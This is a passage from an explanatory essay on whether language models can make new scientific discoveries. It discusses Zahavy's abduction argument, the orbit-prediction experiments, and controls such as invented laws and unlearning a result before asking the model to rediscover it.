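4. That step drew on the physical sensation of falling, which a model trained on text doesn't have.

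Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the most likely of several known diseases. The limit Zahavy claims applies to explanations that have no precedent in language. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes simulated worlds in which a model can act and see what happens.

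The fourth step is the weakest. Einstein had never stood in an accelerating box in deep space, and a model can read many descriptions of falling. The first step also leaves out a conflict that Zahavy mentions elsewhere in the paper. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which did not fit the field theory of electromagnetism. A model that searched for contradictions between theories could find this one without any prediction error, and Zahavy agrees that such a search is plausible.

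*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises two published replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Einstein's route was not the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, and reached the same equations largely by deduction. The theory can therefore be reached without imagining a fall. But quantum field theory dates from the late 1920s, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could not have taken Feynman's route.

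Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. The exception may be large, since Einstein's own step was to recognise that gravity and acceleration, which seemed different, were equivalent.

#### The year's mathematics

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 count against the broad claim that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. Each step in a proof of VP ≠ VNP follows from earlier ones, but the number of possible steps is enormous, and finding a proof that experts had missed takes more than following rules.

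These proofs don't refute Zahavy's narrower claim, because people had already stated the problem and chosen the axioms, and Zahavy had conceded that models were getting good at deduction. He also limits the claim about bodily experience to the physical sciences, although he thinks mathematics needs a jump of its own. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning can by itself explain where new mathematics comes from. If so, classifying these proofs as "deduction" or "abduction" won't settle the matter.

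#### A small test of the jump

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the dispute experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave models an incomplete structure with an obvious way to finish it, then added conditions that ruled out the obvious answer.

In the simplest case there are three sets, *A*, *B* and *C*. *A* and *C* have one element each, one arrow leads from *A* into *B*, and another leads from *B* to *C*. The model must fill in *B*, and the natural choice is a single element. The added conditions describe a shuffle of *B*:

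- Doing the shuffle twice puts everything back.
- The element that *A*'s arrow points to stays where it is.
- At least one element moves.
- *B* has at most three elements.

One element is too few, because it could not move. With two, one has to stay fixed, so the other must stay fixed too. *B* must therefore have three elements, two of which swap places.

On longer chains of this kind, three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Together, the 14 tested models gave the excluded answer once in 13,300 attempts.

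Models can therefore abandon a default answer and build an unfamiliar one, which is more than some critics would expect. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they supplied the conditions the answer had to meet, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should meet. The result fits Zahavy's concession that a model could derive Einstein's theory from the right assumptions.

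### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also make very accurate predictions without learning the law behind them. Planetary orbits are a good test case because Kepler described them as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it had not seen.

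They then checked whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the model further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. After similar training on thousands of simulated systems, they used software to search for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even include distance.

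The task was feasible, because the same software recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used forces produced by a simple program given the true state of each system. The transformer seems to have learned shortcuts that work for positions but fail for forces.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without telling the models that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other times were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so knowing the law was not enough for them to recognise a case of it. The experiment was small, covering only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

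#### The 2026 follow-up

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and Sanborn's team used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

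This improved the predictions, but what the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. The next table shows how well a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from the model's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the model can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it can't see enough of the orbit. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

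*r*(next) ≈ 2*r*(now) − *r*(before) + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. The two positions are given, so the model has to work out the acceleration.

The model that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so Kepler's description would have beaten Newton's in a contest based on accuracy. A better test of whether a model has found a law is to ask it for a quantity that the law determines but training never required, such as a force.

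The follow-up also involves hindsight. The researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two, and looked for forces because they knew forces mattered. Finding a quantity in a network's activity also doesn't mean the network could state the law.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Comparing models with different cutoffs can help to detect recall. To distinguish the other explanations, testers have to change the problem or the model.

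#### Removing evidence and adding distractions

If a model infers its answer from the evidence, it should fail when a necessary piece is removed. If it still succeeds, it must have got the answer from somewhere else. When Shi and colleagues removed the conditions, the three models almost always returned to the obvious answer, so their correct answers depended on the conditions and not on memory of the puzzle.

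Testing for retrieval is harder with a historical discovery. A tester could remove the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate and see whether the model still arrives at general relativity. But Feynman's derivation shows that there is more than one route to the theory, so success without the fact would not prove that the answer had leaked.

Adding irrelevant clues tests whether a model succeeded only because the tester had already picked out the relevant ones. In *MOOSE-Star*'s retrieval test, for example, the small model did much worse when many of the wrong papers were on related topics than when they were random. A model that succeeds with three relevant clues should therefore also be tested with those clues mixed in among dozens of other facts that seemed equally important at the time.

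#### Puzzles without the field's vocabulary

Removing technical terms makes it harder for a model to find the answer by association. In an early abstract for *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without such terms, but they gave no results. The full paper (2025) tests an easier task, in which one model turns the abstract of a machine-learning paper into a problem statement that leaves out the solution, and another model proposes a solution without searching the literature.

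On 1,214 papers from the 2025 ICLR conference, the best system produced a workable solution 74% of the time, according to a model acting as judge. It matched the published solution only 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers.

The low match rate suggests that the models were not simply repeating the papers, but a different answer can still come from memory. For example, on a problem about making a network's confidence more accurate, the paper borrowed ideas from neuroscience, while both models proposed standard statistical methods. Nobody built any of the proposed solutions, so "workable" means only that the judge found them convincing.

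A smaller study used problems from ICLR 2026, which came after the models' cutoffs. Twenty experts compared solutions without knowing which were human. Excluding ties, they judged that the model's solution better addressed the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and was more original in 65.2%. Agreement among the experts was only fair (kappa = 0.24).

The models had more trouble borrowing from distant fields. One paper sped up AI agents with a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear whether those steps will be needed. Both models instead suggested ordinary fixes, such as storing earlier results. This is only one example, but it involves the kind of link between separate literatures that Swanson looked for.

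Changing the words may also leave other clues in place. In the disguised relativity test from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the model recognised a formula after the researchers had replaced every name.

#### Invented laws

A tester can avoid familiar formulas by inventing a law of physics, such as one in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. No text contains the answer, and a model that reports an inverse-square law has probably recalled Newton's law and ignored the data.

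An invented law mainly tests inference, since the model can find it with familiar concepts such as force and distance. Testing whether the model can form a new concept would require a world in which those concepts don't work well, and a way to grade answers that may use terms the tester hadn't thought of.

#### Unlearning a result and asking for it again

The most direct control is to remove a discovery from a model and test whether the model can rediscover it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed removing the result, every rewording of it and the intermediate results that lead to it. The model would then try to derive the result from basic principles, and a proof checker or hidden tests would grade the answer.

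Deciding how much to remove is difficult. The model can piece the answer together from what remains if the tester removes too little, but removing too much leaves it without things that the original discoverer knew.

Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this with their 20 algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They rewarded each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm, until 90% to 96% of its answers to test questions did so. The model then had 128 attempts at programming problems that needed the algorithm, and could run code and get feedback on failed solutions.

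Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Before the unlearning, the two models that reason at length had solved almost all of them. The algorithms that models did recover without hints tended to be simple. With step-by-step hints, the two models that reason at length recovered all 20 at least once, so they could still write the programs once they had the idea.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of the algorithm probably survives unlearning. But unlearning can also damage a model's general ability, which would make the rate too low. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned one algorithm used in file compression, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. That algorithm was one of the nine that no model recovered. The models are also small, so their failures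 are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

A milder version doesn't change the model's weights but prevents the model from writing the algorithm's name. This lowered the success rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models, the largest of which had 31 billion parameters. The average share of algorithms that a model solved at least once fell much less, from 98.8% to 92.5%. The name seems to help a model retrieve a method, but the model can usually find the method without the name.
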